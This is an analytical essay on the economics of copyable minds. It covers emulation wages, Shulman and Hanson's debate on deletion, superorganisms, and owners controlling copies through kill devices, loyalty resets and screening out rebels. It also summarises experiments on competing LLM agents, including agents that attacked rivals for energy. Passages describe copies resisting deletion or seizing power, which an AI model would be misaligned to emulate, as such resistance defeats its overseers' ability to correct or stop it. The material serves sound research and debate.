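Human history gives some reason for optimism, since people in most times, places and occupations seem to have been at least moderately happy, so moderate happiness may have been good for productivity. Bostrom writes that if joyful eagerness is the best state for most jobs, the era of digital workers could be "quite paradisiacal". Hanson is more confident that the emulation economy would contain many lives worth living, because productive people are happier, and he expects successful emulations to be agreeable, conscientious and not neurotic.

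Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that the most productive workers would be happy. A mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified minds in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show others that a person was healthy, popular and confident about the future. If so, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and the surplus could disappear once employers can inspect minds directly. Happy workers might also waste energy or pursue fanciful ideas, while sullen or anxious ones concentrate on avoiding mistakes.

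Working at full effort can also be painful. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill who will not get a break until she dies in 49 years. He does not claim that work would be like this, only that nobody can rule it out.

Hanson's link between productivity and happiness is weaker evidence than it looks. Productive people today may be happy partly because they get higher pay and more respect, and a copy at subsistence would not get higher pay. Also, if anxiety made a contract lawyer 1 percent more productive, the gain would be worth only 2 cents an hour at a wage of 2 dollars, but that could decide which version an owner runs when profits are close to zero.

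The outlook for early emulations still seems somewhat better than Bostrom's uncertainty suggests. Hanson expects brains to remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of adjustments, so owners would mostly have to choose which existing people to copy. Some people already enjoy demanding work and do it very well, and owners could probably find them for many trades. This is much less reassuring for later emulations that engineers can redesign, and almost irrelevant to artificial minds, which might have nothing like pleasure or pain.

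Owners might also threaten their copies with pain. Hanson argues that this would seldom help, since employers in advanced industries hardly ever do it today. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if an employer tried. Stalin and Hitler used pain freely on slave labourers because the workers could not leave, and Caplan adds that fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists. The rarity of pain in advanced industries today is therefore weak evidence about workers who cannot quit.

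Hanson's other reply is that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. If a free lawyer will work for $2.18 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, an owner saves only 18 cents an hour by not paying her. But the owners in Caplan's scenario use threats to get more work out of each hour, and that profit remains when wages are low. A free copy could leave an employer who threatened her, but without savings she would have to find another job before her next hardware bill.

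## Would copies that accept deletion displace those that do not?

A copy that can't pay its next hardware bill loses the machine it runs on. At subsistence, this can happen to a copy whose work is as good as ever, because a rival's work has become slightly better. Shulman explained how in a November 2008 blog post, *“Evicting” Brain Emulations*.

He imagined a server farm with millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, who specialise in the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of Bob, a programmer who knows the new one, offer to do the work for less. Suppose an Alice and a Bob each cost 2 dollars an hour to run, but a Bob gets 5 percent more done. Once there are enough Bobs, competition lowers an Alice's pay to about 1.90 dollars an hour. Each Alice then loses nearly 10 cents an hour, so savings of 100 dollars last her about six weeks.

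The Alices can't easily retrain, because a copy at subsistence can't spare thousands of hours to study. Teaching each of them would also be wasteful, since an investor can pay one programmer to learn the new language and then copy her. Shulman expected investors to do this even after modest changes in the market, causing repeated waves of evictions. Most of the population would live at subsistence and expect to fall below it soon.

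### What eviction means for property

Shulman doubted that the Alices would accept deletion without resisting. They are a close-knit group of millions who all face death at about the same time, and other copies who expect the same fate might join them. His post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who thought it unrealistic that emulations would let humans, who are slower and fewer, trade them as assets for more than a week.

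Legal ownership might not protect the owners, because political and military power often depends more on numbers, skills and weapons than on legal title. Shulman concluded that owners would probably lose their property unless they could reliably make copies obey, by force or by controlling what the copies want. Humans who were supposed to live on land and shares after their wages fell would face the same threat, because their income depends on police and courts, which copies might well staff.

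Hanson answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He argued that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery, starvation of the poor and the killing of unproductive old people, mostly without totalitarian governments. In his view, only rich societies have the means to treat every death as a disaster.

He also suggested several ways to avoid revolts without enslaving anyone. Lenders could build devices into the hardware to track and disable it, introduce new versions gradually, and avoid housing copies together if they will become obsolete at the same time. They could also choose minds that do not revolt in simulated tests. A lineage could train for several trades so that it would survive the loss of one. Alternatively, other copies of the same mind could own the machines and switch them off.

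Hanson's historical examples support his view less than his list of precautions does. Many slaves and famine victims had no power to resist, so their submission does not show that they accepted their fate. The precautions could work even on copies that did not accept deletion, and Shulman agreed that they might. But he thought this proved his point, since Hanson's scenario would then rely on powerful methods of control. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers check whether applicants have a peaceful work history. But a driver survives the loss of her car, so she has much less reason to fight than a copy facing deletion.

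Lenders might also have to promise copies a retirement, perhaps endless life in a slow virtual world. Suppose a programmer works at human speed and retires to a thousandth of that speed. Her hardware then costs 17.52 dollars a year, and 350 dollars invested at 5 percent would pay for it forever. Saving less than 2 cents an hour over a career of 20,000 hours would be enough. She would experience only about nine hours of retirement each year. Even this small cost matters at subsistence, and Hanson expected cultures that could do without such guarantees to have a substantial advantage.

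### What a superorganism can do

Owners would need less control over copies that were willing to be deleted. In his 2010 paper, Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argued that such a group would be much more productive than emulations who each want to survive.

Part of the gain comes from restarting work from a rested saved copy and deleting the tired one. If a task requires preparation, the lineage can save a new copy after the mind has learned what it needs.

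Suppose a digital lawyer needs two hours to read a case file and then 20 minutes to check each of 50 clauses. If she works alone for 12 hours a day, she finishes about 31 hours after she started and needs hardware the whole time. If she saves her state after reading the file and starts 50 copies from it, they finish 2 hours and 20 minutes after she started, and the whole job uses about 19 hours of hardware. Shulman expected even larger gains, perhaps several times the output on tasks under an hour, because people also slow down when they are bored or distracted.

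A superorganism could also use the method described earlier, trying changes on many copies, to improve its training, and delete all but the best performers. If 1,000 copies each try a different course for a month, at 2 dollars an hour per copy, the experiment costs 1.44 million dollars. If the best course raises the output of a million copies by 1 percent, the gain is about 20,000 dollars an hour, which repays the cost in three days.

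Shulman expected most direct changes to a mind's software to leave it impaired or mentally ill. Some useful changes might work only on the mind used in the experiments, so rivals could not use them and the lineage's lead would grow with each round.

He thought such experiments would be possible only if the group could delete the failures and reuse their hardware. That seems too strong a condition. Keeping the 999 unsuccessful copies running would cost about 2,000 dollars an hour. This would use up a tenth of the gain for a lineage of a million, but all of it for a lineage of 100,000. Storing their files without running them would also free the hardware, though the copies would still have to accept being stopped, perhaps forever.

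Frequent resets would also keep the group's values stable. The group could test a saved mind thoroughly by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software. It could then replace each copy with a fresh one before new experiences changed the copy's loyalties. Millions of copies could then trust each other without relying on courts, and Shulman thought they might help enforce treaties between rival groups.

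### How a modest advantage becomes dominance

The Bobs could displace the Alices with a lead of only 5 percent because the Alices' pay barely covered their running cost. If the Alices had been earning 3 dollars an hour, the same lead would have reduced their pay to 2.86 dollars, still well above that cost. Shulman therefore expected superorganisms to make up most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. Self-concerned copies who live on wages could no longer afford hardware, although those with enough property still could.

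A superorganism could also limit its own numbers. In the trade described earlier, 2.5 million copies earn 2 dollars an hour and demand has an elasticity of 2. Suppose a superorganism's members do twice as much work per hour as their rivals at the same running cost. The superorganism then pays only 1 dollar for the amount of work a rival does in an hour.

If the group charges slightly less than 2 dollars for that amount of work, no rival that depends on wages can stay in business. The group can serve the whole market with about 1.25 million copies and earn a surplus of nearly 2.5 million dollars an hour. If its members instead copied themselves whenever another copy could cover its own costs, they would number 5 million, the price would fall to 1 dollar, and the surplus would disappear.

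Members of a superorganism would have no motive to copy themselves secretly, because they care about how the group does as a whole. Shulman pointed out that a superorganism could therefore pay for its experiments without relying on patents or copyright, which would be hard to enforce when pirates have so much to gain.

So the dominant group might earn well above subsistence. But it might spend the money on more experiments, and competition from another superorganism would reduce its surplus. If two equally productive groups each chose how many copies to run, the price in this example would be $1.33.

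Shulman extended the argument to rivalry between countries. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who want to survive would see this as a terrible risk. A superorganism might see it as ordinary deletion on a larger scale, because it could make new copies as soon as it had rebuilt its hardware. Rebuilding would take a little over three months if it could double its hardware every month.

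### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of these gains at low cost. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and more efficient farmers have often displaced less efficient ones. Unlike a farmer, an emulation could agree before her copy is made that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay.

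Such a system has to protect each lineage from theft and enslavement by others anyway. Hanson thought that applying the same rules within a lineage would take little extra effort, probably much less than making all its members share the same values.

His doubts about shared values rest partly on how minds and organisations work. He read Shulman as assuming that a mind's values could be stored in a fairly small file, and that putting the same file in every part of a large system would be no harder than putting a different file in each. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, and parts of a group that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. Those differences could be hard to find and remove. Firms and teams share values more closely than nations do, which suggests that keeping values the same gets harder as groups grow. People who want exactly the same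 thing can also coordinate badly.

Evolution has long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so Hanson expected that making them even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

He also objected that one template would adapt poorly to many tasks. If copies of one mind learn law, programming and bookkeeping separately, there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into a single mind. A template that is fairly good at all three may be worse at each than a specialist. If the template is 10 percent slower, the group has to cut its costs by 10 percent to keep up. The group could keep a separate template for each trade, but the templates would have different experiences, and their values could diverge during training.

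Hanson accepted part of Shulman's argument. He expected all the workers in a certain range of tasks to be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and he expected these copies to agree on values more easily. He thought this might make groups with shared values somewhat larger than today's, but saw no reason to expect them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

A copy's agreement to be deleted is weakest just before her life ends. In a 2008 exchange, Hanson argued that possible people would prefer a chance at a short life to no life, and Shulman replied that possible people can't take part in a deal. An original can perhaps agree on her copy's behalf, since the two are alike at the moment of copying. But an hour later only the copy faces deletion, and she may regret the agreement. If she spends the last ten minutes of an hour's job looking for a way to escape, she does a sixth less work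 even if she doesn't find one.

Hanson conceded that selection would somewhat favor humans and emulations who accept such deals peacefully, but thought it would fall well short of producing devotion to a superorganism. This seems right for most work. A lawyer can finish her hour calmly because she accepted the terms, without caring what her lineage wants. Shulman's case is stronger where members profit only if the whole group holds back, as when it limits its numbers, because each member can gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Neither measured the costs or savings from loyalty, so the size of the winning groups remains uncertain.

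### Why deletion might not count as death

*Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), a blog post about *The Age of Em*, describes an alternative to deletion. An emulation splits off copies called spurs to do menial tasks in parallel. A spur might work for only a few minutes and then retire for a long time, running at a slower speed that uses less power.

Retirement at a slow speed may still be too expensive if the spur is to experience much of it, because a subjective hour costs no less when it is run slowly. A spur that works for ten minutes and then experiences ten hours of retirement uses 61 times as much computing as one that ends when its work does. Running the retirement slowly spreads out the cost but lowers the total only if hardware gets cheaper in the meantime. For a programmer with a career of 20,000 hours, the same ten hours would add only 0.05 percent to the computing used. The pressure to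 accept an immediate end is therefore much stronger in jobs that last minutes than in long careers.

Some views of personal identity would make deletion easier to accept. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is Relation R, rather than identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness, continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember little of being 10, but such a chain can still link her to the girl through the years between.

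Parfit's best-known example is a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. If Relation R is what matters and the machine counts as the right kind of cause, the traveller has lost nothing important. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophy faculty questioned accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies.

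When a spur is deleted, by contrast, nobody continues from its final state, and only its original and perhaps other copies remain. Shulman notes this difference but says that someone who cares about psychological similarity might regard the deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. After one hour, a copy of a 40-year-old woman shares all but about one part in 350,000 of her past with the original.

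The comparison with drinking is imperfect because the drinker's brain carries on from the forgotten evening, while the spur's last hour leads to no later experience. Relation R connects the spur to its original only if the chain of psychological connections may run back to the moment of copying and then forward again. The loss also grows the longer a copy lives separately. After ten years, it has friends, skills and plans that the original does not share.

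These views are even less comforting for the Alices. When a whole lineage loses its trade, there may be no other Alice still running, and the Bobs who replace the Alices are not copies of them. A stored file might leave some hope, but only if someone has a reason to run it again.

People can also accept deletion while believing it is death. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects. Someone who cares only about results might agree to be replaced by a copy that will do more good.

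### Why selection would favour such minds

People already differ in these attitudes, so selection could begin with the choice of whom to scan. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Hanson predicts that most emulations will descend from a few hundred highly productive humans. If a few people who are good enough at a job also accept deletion, their copies could fill it, just as three willing lawyers were enough to fill a trade.

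Shulman also expected lineages to strengthen these attitudes through training. Suppose Anna makes two copies and cares about both of them but not about their other relatives. She will usually prefer each copy to care about the other as much as about itself, because each will then make sacrifices when the other gains more than it loses. Even an emulation who starts out caring only about her own future selves therefore has a reason to make her descendants care about one another.

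Culture could add to the effect. In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson compares the copies in a lineage to the personalities, or "alters", of someone with multiple personalities. He writes that alters seem to have their own beliefs and memories, but the public accepts treatment that removes them because they are easy to create and usually make the person less productive. He expects emulations to adopt whatever attitudes make their lineage most productive, including a casual attitude to ending copies. His example shows how other people regard alters, so it is weak evidence that a copy would be casual about its own end.

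Selection for these attitudes does not depend on whether they are correct. A lineage that wrongly believes deletion is harmless saves as much hardware as one that believes it correctly, so the belief could become almost universal even if every deletion were a death. Artificial minds might not need a theory of identity to accept deletion, because their designers could try to build them without any wish to go on living.

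## What happened when programs and AI agents were made to compete for resources?

Nobody can test these predictions on emulations yet, but scientists have run competitions between simpler replicators since the 1960s, and recently between AI agents. In most of the experiments, selection removed anything that used resources without benefiting the competitor, sometimes including things a customer would have wanted to keep.

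### Replicators that shrank

In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. His group repeatedly moved a little of the mixture to a fresh tube and let the copying continue. The review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that after 74 rounds the RNA had lost all three of its genes. The virus needs these genes for its protein coat and other parts, but in the tube they only slowed copying. The RNA kept the sequence the enzyme recognises, because the enzyme would not have copied it otherwise.

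Accounts differ on how far the RNA shrank. *Viruses and Evolution* says it went from 4,217 building blocks to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* says it went from 3,300 to 470. The two sources may be describing different runs, but either way the molecule lost at least 85 percent of its length. According to *Protein engineering*, the shortened RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor.

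Selection could also produce new traits if they helped with copying. When Spiegelman's group added a chemical that hinders the copying enzyme, the RNA picked up three small mutations within 25 rounds and became more resistant to the chemical.

Computer programs have shrunk in a similar way. Ray (1995) describes the first program in Tierra, a simulated world where short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. It had 80 instructions, of which 48 only marked places in the code so that the program could find its own beginning and end. The smallest descendant that could still copy itself without help had 22. Removing all the markers would have left 32, so the copying code itself must also have become shorter. Parasites with 45 instructions also evolved, and they used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. But the shortest program did not always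 win, and one highly optimised descendant had 72 instructions.

The RNA and the programs in Tierra only had to copy themselves to spread, so it is not surprising that they lost much of what copying didn't require. A digital worker also has to produce something that somebody will pay for.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, let populations of twenty AI agents earn money by answering arithmetic questions. All agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population answered the same question, such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936.

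Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new agent took its place, also with 1,000 units. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The language model made the changes, following an instruction to rewrite the prompt with variation.

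One market charged agents 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Another charged nothing for tokens but fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In a neutral version without money, two random agents left each round, and altered copies of random others replaced them. This version shows how prompts change when nothing selects among them. The researchers ran each version ten times.

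The agents received no information about how the market paid them or whether their answers were right, and they kept no memory of earlier rounds. They could not have decided to save tokens, so any saving had to come from changes in which prompts survived.

| | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per correct answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
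| Charge for tokens | 309 → 160 | 37% → 10% | 840 → 1,600 |
| Fine for errors | 312 → 443 | 37% → 94% | 840 → 470 |
| Neutral | 310 → 383 | 38% → 67% | 820 → 570 |

When tokens cost money, agents came to write about half as many, mostly by leaving out their intermediate steps. Their prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations when errors cost money.

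Accuracy collapsed in the token market because language models usually multiply large numbers incorrectly when they don't write down the steps, not because any rule punished correct answers. Across all 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82.

Selection made answers cheaper to produce, but buyers did badly. They paid 100 units for every answer throughout, and as fewer answers were correct, the price of a correct one rose from about 270 units to 1,000. The number of tokens used per correct answer also nearly doubled, as the last column of the table shows.

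This matters for the argument that rest survives if it raises earnings enough to cover its cost. Suppose a rested lawyer makes fewer mistakes, but her clients pay the same for a bad contract as for a good one. Her rest earns nothing, so a lineage that skips rest will grow faster. But the experiment did not test leisure directly, because the agents only answered questions and had no free time to lose. Selection removed part of their work instead.

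### Chance and descent

The neutral version matters because prompts might change even without selection. Token use and accuracy both rose in that version, though with only ten runs this could be chance. The language model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them.

If so, the result in the token market is more impressive, because selection had to work against this tendency. The other market is harder to interpret. Its agents ended up more accurate than the neutral ones, at 94 percent against 67 percent, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference in token use, 443 against 383, could easily be due to chance, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the rise to selection.

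In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, the whole final population descended from just one of the original twenty agents. This never happened in the neutral version, where an average of 6.7 original agents had surviving descendants, even though agents left at about the same rate of two a round. The largest lineage made up 93 percent of the final population in the runs with a charge and 32 percent in the neutral version.

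In the market with fines, descendants of an average of 5.1 founders survived. This market also had far fewer bankruptcies, less than one a round, so its lineages had less time to replace one another.

This fits Hanson's expectation that copies of a few originals could soon fill a trade. But there were only twenty agents, and populations that small lose lineages quickly even by chance. The members of a winning lineage were also not exact copies, because each new agent had a rewritten prompt.

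### Why the experiment has no wage

In the first round of the token market, the average agent earned 100 units and paid 309, so its starting 1,000 units would have lasted just under five rounds. By the last round it paid 160 and was still losing 60 units a round, a rate at which 1,000 units would have lasted nearly 17 rounds.

The average agent therefore never reached subsistence, which would have required using only 100 tokens, though some individual agents may have. The population survived because every replacement arrived with another 1,000 units, which no real market would provide. Longer runs might show whether token use eventually falls to 100.

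The agents in the other market did much better. With a fine of 500 units, an agent breaks even if it gets 80 percent of its answers right. The average agent lost 215 units a round at first and gained about 70 a round by the end.

According to the wage argument, such a profit would attract more copies until pay fell. With 6 percent of answers wrong, the average fine is 30 units a round, so pay could fall from 100 units to 30 before the profit disappeared. But the experiment fixed the number of agents at twenty and the pay at 100, and no agent could offer to work for less. It therefore tested whether selection changes the workers, not whether competition would lower their wages.

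Real customers usually care about both cost and quality, but no version of the experiment charged agents for both tokens and errors. The final averages give a rough idea of what might happen if one did. A careful agent from the market with fines would pay 443 units for tokens and 30 in fines, or 473 a round. A careless agent from the token market would pay 160 for tokens and 450 in fines, or 610 a round. Neither could survive on an income of 100, but the careful agent would last longer unless the fine for an error were below about 337 units.

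How strongly competition favors cheaper agents therefore depends on how well customers can detect bad work and how heavily they penalize it. Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some fields nobody can check an AI system's answers, and in others nobody does. They used one language model and one kind of question, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with others.

### A market that pays for results

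In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents could earn money only by contributing to a solution. At each step of a problem, agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own step brings. An agent can therefore also earn money from a step that brings no reward itself but helps the agents that follow. Between problems, agents may have to pay rent. Bankrupt agents drop out, and altered copies of rich agents join.

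The agents in a maths test had narrow roles, such as planning or checking, and could write only short passages. Together they solved 15.9 percent of the problems at first. After training, they solved 43.9 percent on average and 57.0 percent in the best run. The same language model solved 51.9 percent when it worked on whole problems alone, so the average population still did worse than the single agent. On a test of financial research, the average population beat the single agent by 52.5 percent to 45.0.

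In the financial test, each specialist could use only one tool. Qi and colleagues also added a generalist that could use all of them. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while some types of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. This somewhat supports Hanson's doubt that one template could serve many trades, although all the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions.

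Rent in this market works like a running cost, but raising it tenfold lowered the average maths score only from 43.9 to 41.8. So selection does not have to make workers careless when they are under pressure to cover their costs, and it can preserve expensive skills if customers pay for what those skills produce. The market did not set a wage in the usual sense, because each agent's bid never changed after it joined.

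### When the cheapest replicator fails

A replicator can also come to use too few resources to function. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied tiny language models that each write a text, which a computer uses to build and train the next model. Errors in the text act as mutations.

In the main experiment, 100 of these models competed in each generation. Each could use 40 trillion computing operations, which had to cover its own training and about one trillion operations per offspring. The computer then drew the next 100 models at random from all the offspring. A model could win more places by using fewer operations for training, which left more for producing offspring, or by copying itself more accurately, so that more of its offspring worked.

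Over 16 generations, the average share of exact copies rose from 5.5 percent to 92 percent, while the cost of training barely changed. Two mutations explain most of the increase, and every working model in the last generation had both.

| | Training cost, trillion operations | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
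| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation spread even though it made training use 19 percent more resources. Halving the resources the ancestor needed for training would have given it 32 offspring instead of 24, but most would still have been faulty. The two mutations together produced about ten times as many exact copies. The same reasoning applies to a lawyer whose training is expensive but makes her much more useful.

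In an earlier trial, the computer chose parents only by how few resources they used in training. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Computation fell the most when Hintze followed a single lineage and scored each model on both how accurately it copied and how little computation it used. The number of operations needed to make a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion. The models lost their attention layer, which lets a language model relate one piece of text to another, because they could repeat a fixed text without it.

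This lineage also carried a short story that did not improve its score. Each cut to the story reduced the resources needed for later copies, and after 300 steps it had lost its title and some of its words and had shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282.

Another lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start, but correct answers did not count towards its score. After 300 steps it could answer 84. Errors slowly damaged its knowledge of the facts because nothing selected against the damage.

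A third lineage was scored only on how well it played a simple game of catching falling blocks. It played perfectly after 107 steps. Meanwhile, the computation required per copy had doubled, from 11.5 trillion operations to 23.1 trillion, because a mutation made training longer and the score did not penalize the extra computation. Selection removes an unrewarded feature quickly only if the feature uses a lot of resources and that use affects survival. Otherwise the feature may last a long time, gradually decaying if copying is imperfect.

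A population of digital workers could lose a fondness for music in either of these ways, or it could survive both. It is like the story if it takes up hardware time and earns nothing, but more like the facts if it uses almost no hardware time, in which case accurate copying could preserve it.

### Why perfect copying ends evolution

Accurate copying helps a lineage in the short run because fewer of its offspring are faulty. But exact copying produces no variation for selection to act on, and Hintze found that this can stop a population from evolving.

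In this experiment, models passed their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to their offspring with a few random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful changes built up. Twelve survived because a mutation had switched off the mutation step. For 20 generations, every offspring in these populations had exactly the same weights as its parent.

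A model that has stopped mutating spreads because none of its offspring inherits a new fatal error. Once it has taken over, the population can no longer adapt, even if a better version is only a small change away. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which an exact copy could not reproduce, and all 80 died out.

Software, unlike living things, can be copied without any errors. A population of exactly copied lawyers would therefore change only through learning, editing or new scans. In the arithmetic market, prompts kept changing because the experiment required every new agent's prompt to be rewritten.

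The models in these experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million adjustable numbers, and most did little except copy themselves. They can show how selection acts on replicators, but they have nothing like the experiences or wishes that make the future of copyable minds a moral question.

Hintze also tried a larger model with 600 million such numbers, which generated examples to train a new model. After about two days of training on a data-centre processor, the new model beat guessing on a set of tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Making 100 better copies would take one consumer graphics card about four and a half years, so repeating the population experiment with models of this size is impractical for now.

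### When stealing does not pay

Competition for resources does not always favour those who take the most. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. Each instruction used one unit, and a program could reproduce by writing its own code over its partner's. It could also steal energy, but a fifth of what it took was lost.

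Self-copying programs evolved, and stealing became rare, even though programs met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. Stealing gave a program energy at first, but it also destroyed energy that both programs needed to keep running, so programs that stole often failed before they finished copying themselves.

In the researchers' simplified model, copying takes about 11 units of energy, so a program that did not steal could save up to 13 units a round. This is well above subsistence. The number of programs was fixed, so population growth could not use up the surplus. The savings helped programs compete rather than giving them anything like leisure, because a program with more energy than its partner runs faster, which helped it overwrite the partner first.

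So these programs avoided theft without being kind to one another. This also depended on theft being wasteful, and the researchers left out the case in which a thief keeps everything it steals. When some programs received more energy than others, populations with random partners collapsed into simpler programs with less energy. Populations in which programs met only their neighbours stayed more complex and kept more energy.

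### Room to grow

Most of these experiments kept the population at a fixed size, so they could not show numbers growing until incomes fell to subsistence. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) came closer. The researchers put language model agents on a grid with patches of food. Agents used energy to move, died when they ran out, and could use 150 units to produce an offspring. The researchers listed reproduction as an option in the instructions but did not tell agents to reproduce or survive.

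When food was plentiful, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. Most agents reproduced as soon as they had roughly the required 150 units, though some saved more first. This is the first half of Malthus's mechanism, in which higher income leads to more offspring.

The second half did not follow, because the cost of running the agents' language model stopped population growth before food ran short. The researchers used only one cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, for this test and limited later populations to 60 agents.

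A separate experiment tested scarcity by giving two agents 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 percent. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials for each model. Adding one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attacks to 16.7 percent of trials.

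Masumori and Ikegami think the drop may mean that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. A model adjusting its behaviour to the kind of story its instructions suggest would explain the drop at least as well. Either way, six trials with models from 2024 and 2025 provide little evidence about how a population of digital workers would treat its poorest members.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

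In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on the real internet, where they could write, publish and use online services. Every call to a language model reduced their budget, which started at 600 dollars, and an agent that ran out of money would stop.

None of the agents earned enough to continue. From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of 15 dollars a day. About five weeks later, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for 5 dollars. This was the first income any of them had earned independently.

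Part of the problem was that websites expect human users and ask for phone numbers or set tests that agents cannot pass. The agents were also poor at finding profitable work. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking up every five minutes overnight and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval.

One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another turned simulations into animations made of text. Nobody had assigned this work, and it earned them nothing. The allowance covered its cost, and no thriftier agent was multiplying and replacing the composer. The trial is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone, because the researchers kept changing the system and told the agents that they were artificial life.

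It also doesn't test the wage argument, which requires workers that earn more than they cost to run. Nobody would gain by running a second copy of the composer at a loss, so competition among its copies could not begin.

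## Do today's AI systems meet the conditions?

Customers already pay for the work of AI agents, so someone gains by running more of them. A copy of Hanson's contract lawyer pays for her hardware out of her own wage, but the money earned by the agents of late 2026 goes to a company, so competition affects an agent's income differently.

### Copies without wages

Today's agents meet the copying condition very well. A developer can start as many instances of a model as the available hardware can hold, and instances can share a machine. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives the example of one model on one cluster of processors acting as a hundred different virtual friends.

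But an agent earns no wage and owns nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary agents as dependent on a human sponsor, who supplies their accounts, hardware and means of payment. The sponsor can stop an agent by shutting down its process or withdrawing its credentials.

In a trivial sense, such an agent is already at subsistence, because somebody else owns it and keeps whatever its work earns above its running costs. Suppose a customer pays 10 dollars for an hour of work that costs 1 dollar to run. The agent gets 1 dollar's worth of hardware and the developer keeps 9 dollars. If competition lowers the price to 2 dollars, the developer keeps only 1 dollar, but the agent gets the same hardware. The wage argument therefore applies to the price of an agent's work, which matters to developers, customers and the people who compete with agents for jobs.

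In Malthus's model, the same couple decides to have a child and pays for it. For AI agents, several parties share these roles. A customer starts another instance when its work is worth more than the price. The developer sets that price and decides which models to keep offering, and the owner of the data centre decides whether to buy more processors. The developer's revenue is the closest thing to a family's income, and it can pay for more hardware and for training the next model. More revenue leads to more instances, as higher incomes led to more children.

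A developer can also limit the number of copies more easily than a lineage of free lawyers could. An ordinary agent can't profit from secretly copying itself, because it has no account to receive the extra income.

### Whether competition pushes prices down to the running cost

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. This comes close to the free entry that Hanson's argument requires. Hosting companies did not pay to train these models, so competition among them can push the price down to the cost of hardware, power and upkeep, plus a small margin.

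A developer that keeps its weights secret has to recover its training costs. Suppose it spends $3 billion training a model and sells 10 billion hours of the model's work before a newer one replaces it. If running the model costs $1 an hour, the developer must charge at least $1.30 an hour, including 30 cents for training. How much it can charge depends on how good the freely available models are.

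| Work an open model does per hour, compared with the closed one | Highest price for the closed model, per hour | Left over for training, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 90% | $1.11 | $0.11 |
| 80% | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $1.00 |

The developer breaks even only if the best open model does at most about 77 percent as much work per hour as the developer's own. If a new model makes the old one obsolete twice as fast, the developer must earn 60 cents an hour to cover training, so it needs a larger lead. Developers of the best models can therefore charge well above running cost as long as they stay ahead, while older and simpler work becomes cheap.

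The evidence on actual running costs is thin. Qu and colleagues cite about 1 dollar an hour for the M2.5 model in certain configurations, but this is a single figure from the model's own developer, the Chinese company MiniMax. It is half the rent Zhu assumed for one high-end processor, which is possible if several instances share a processor.

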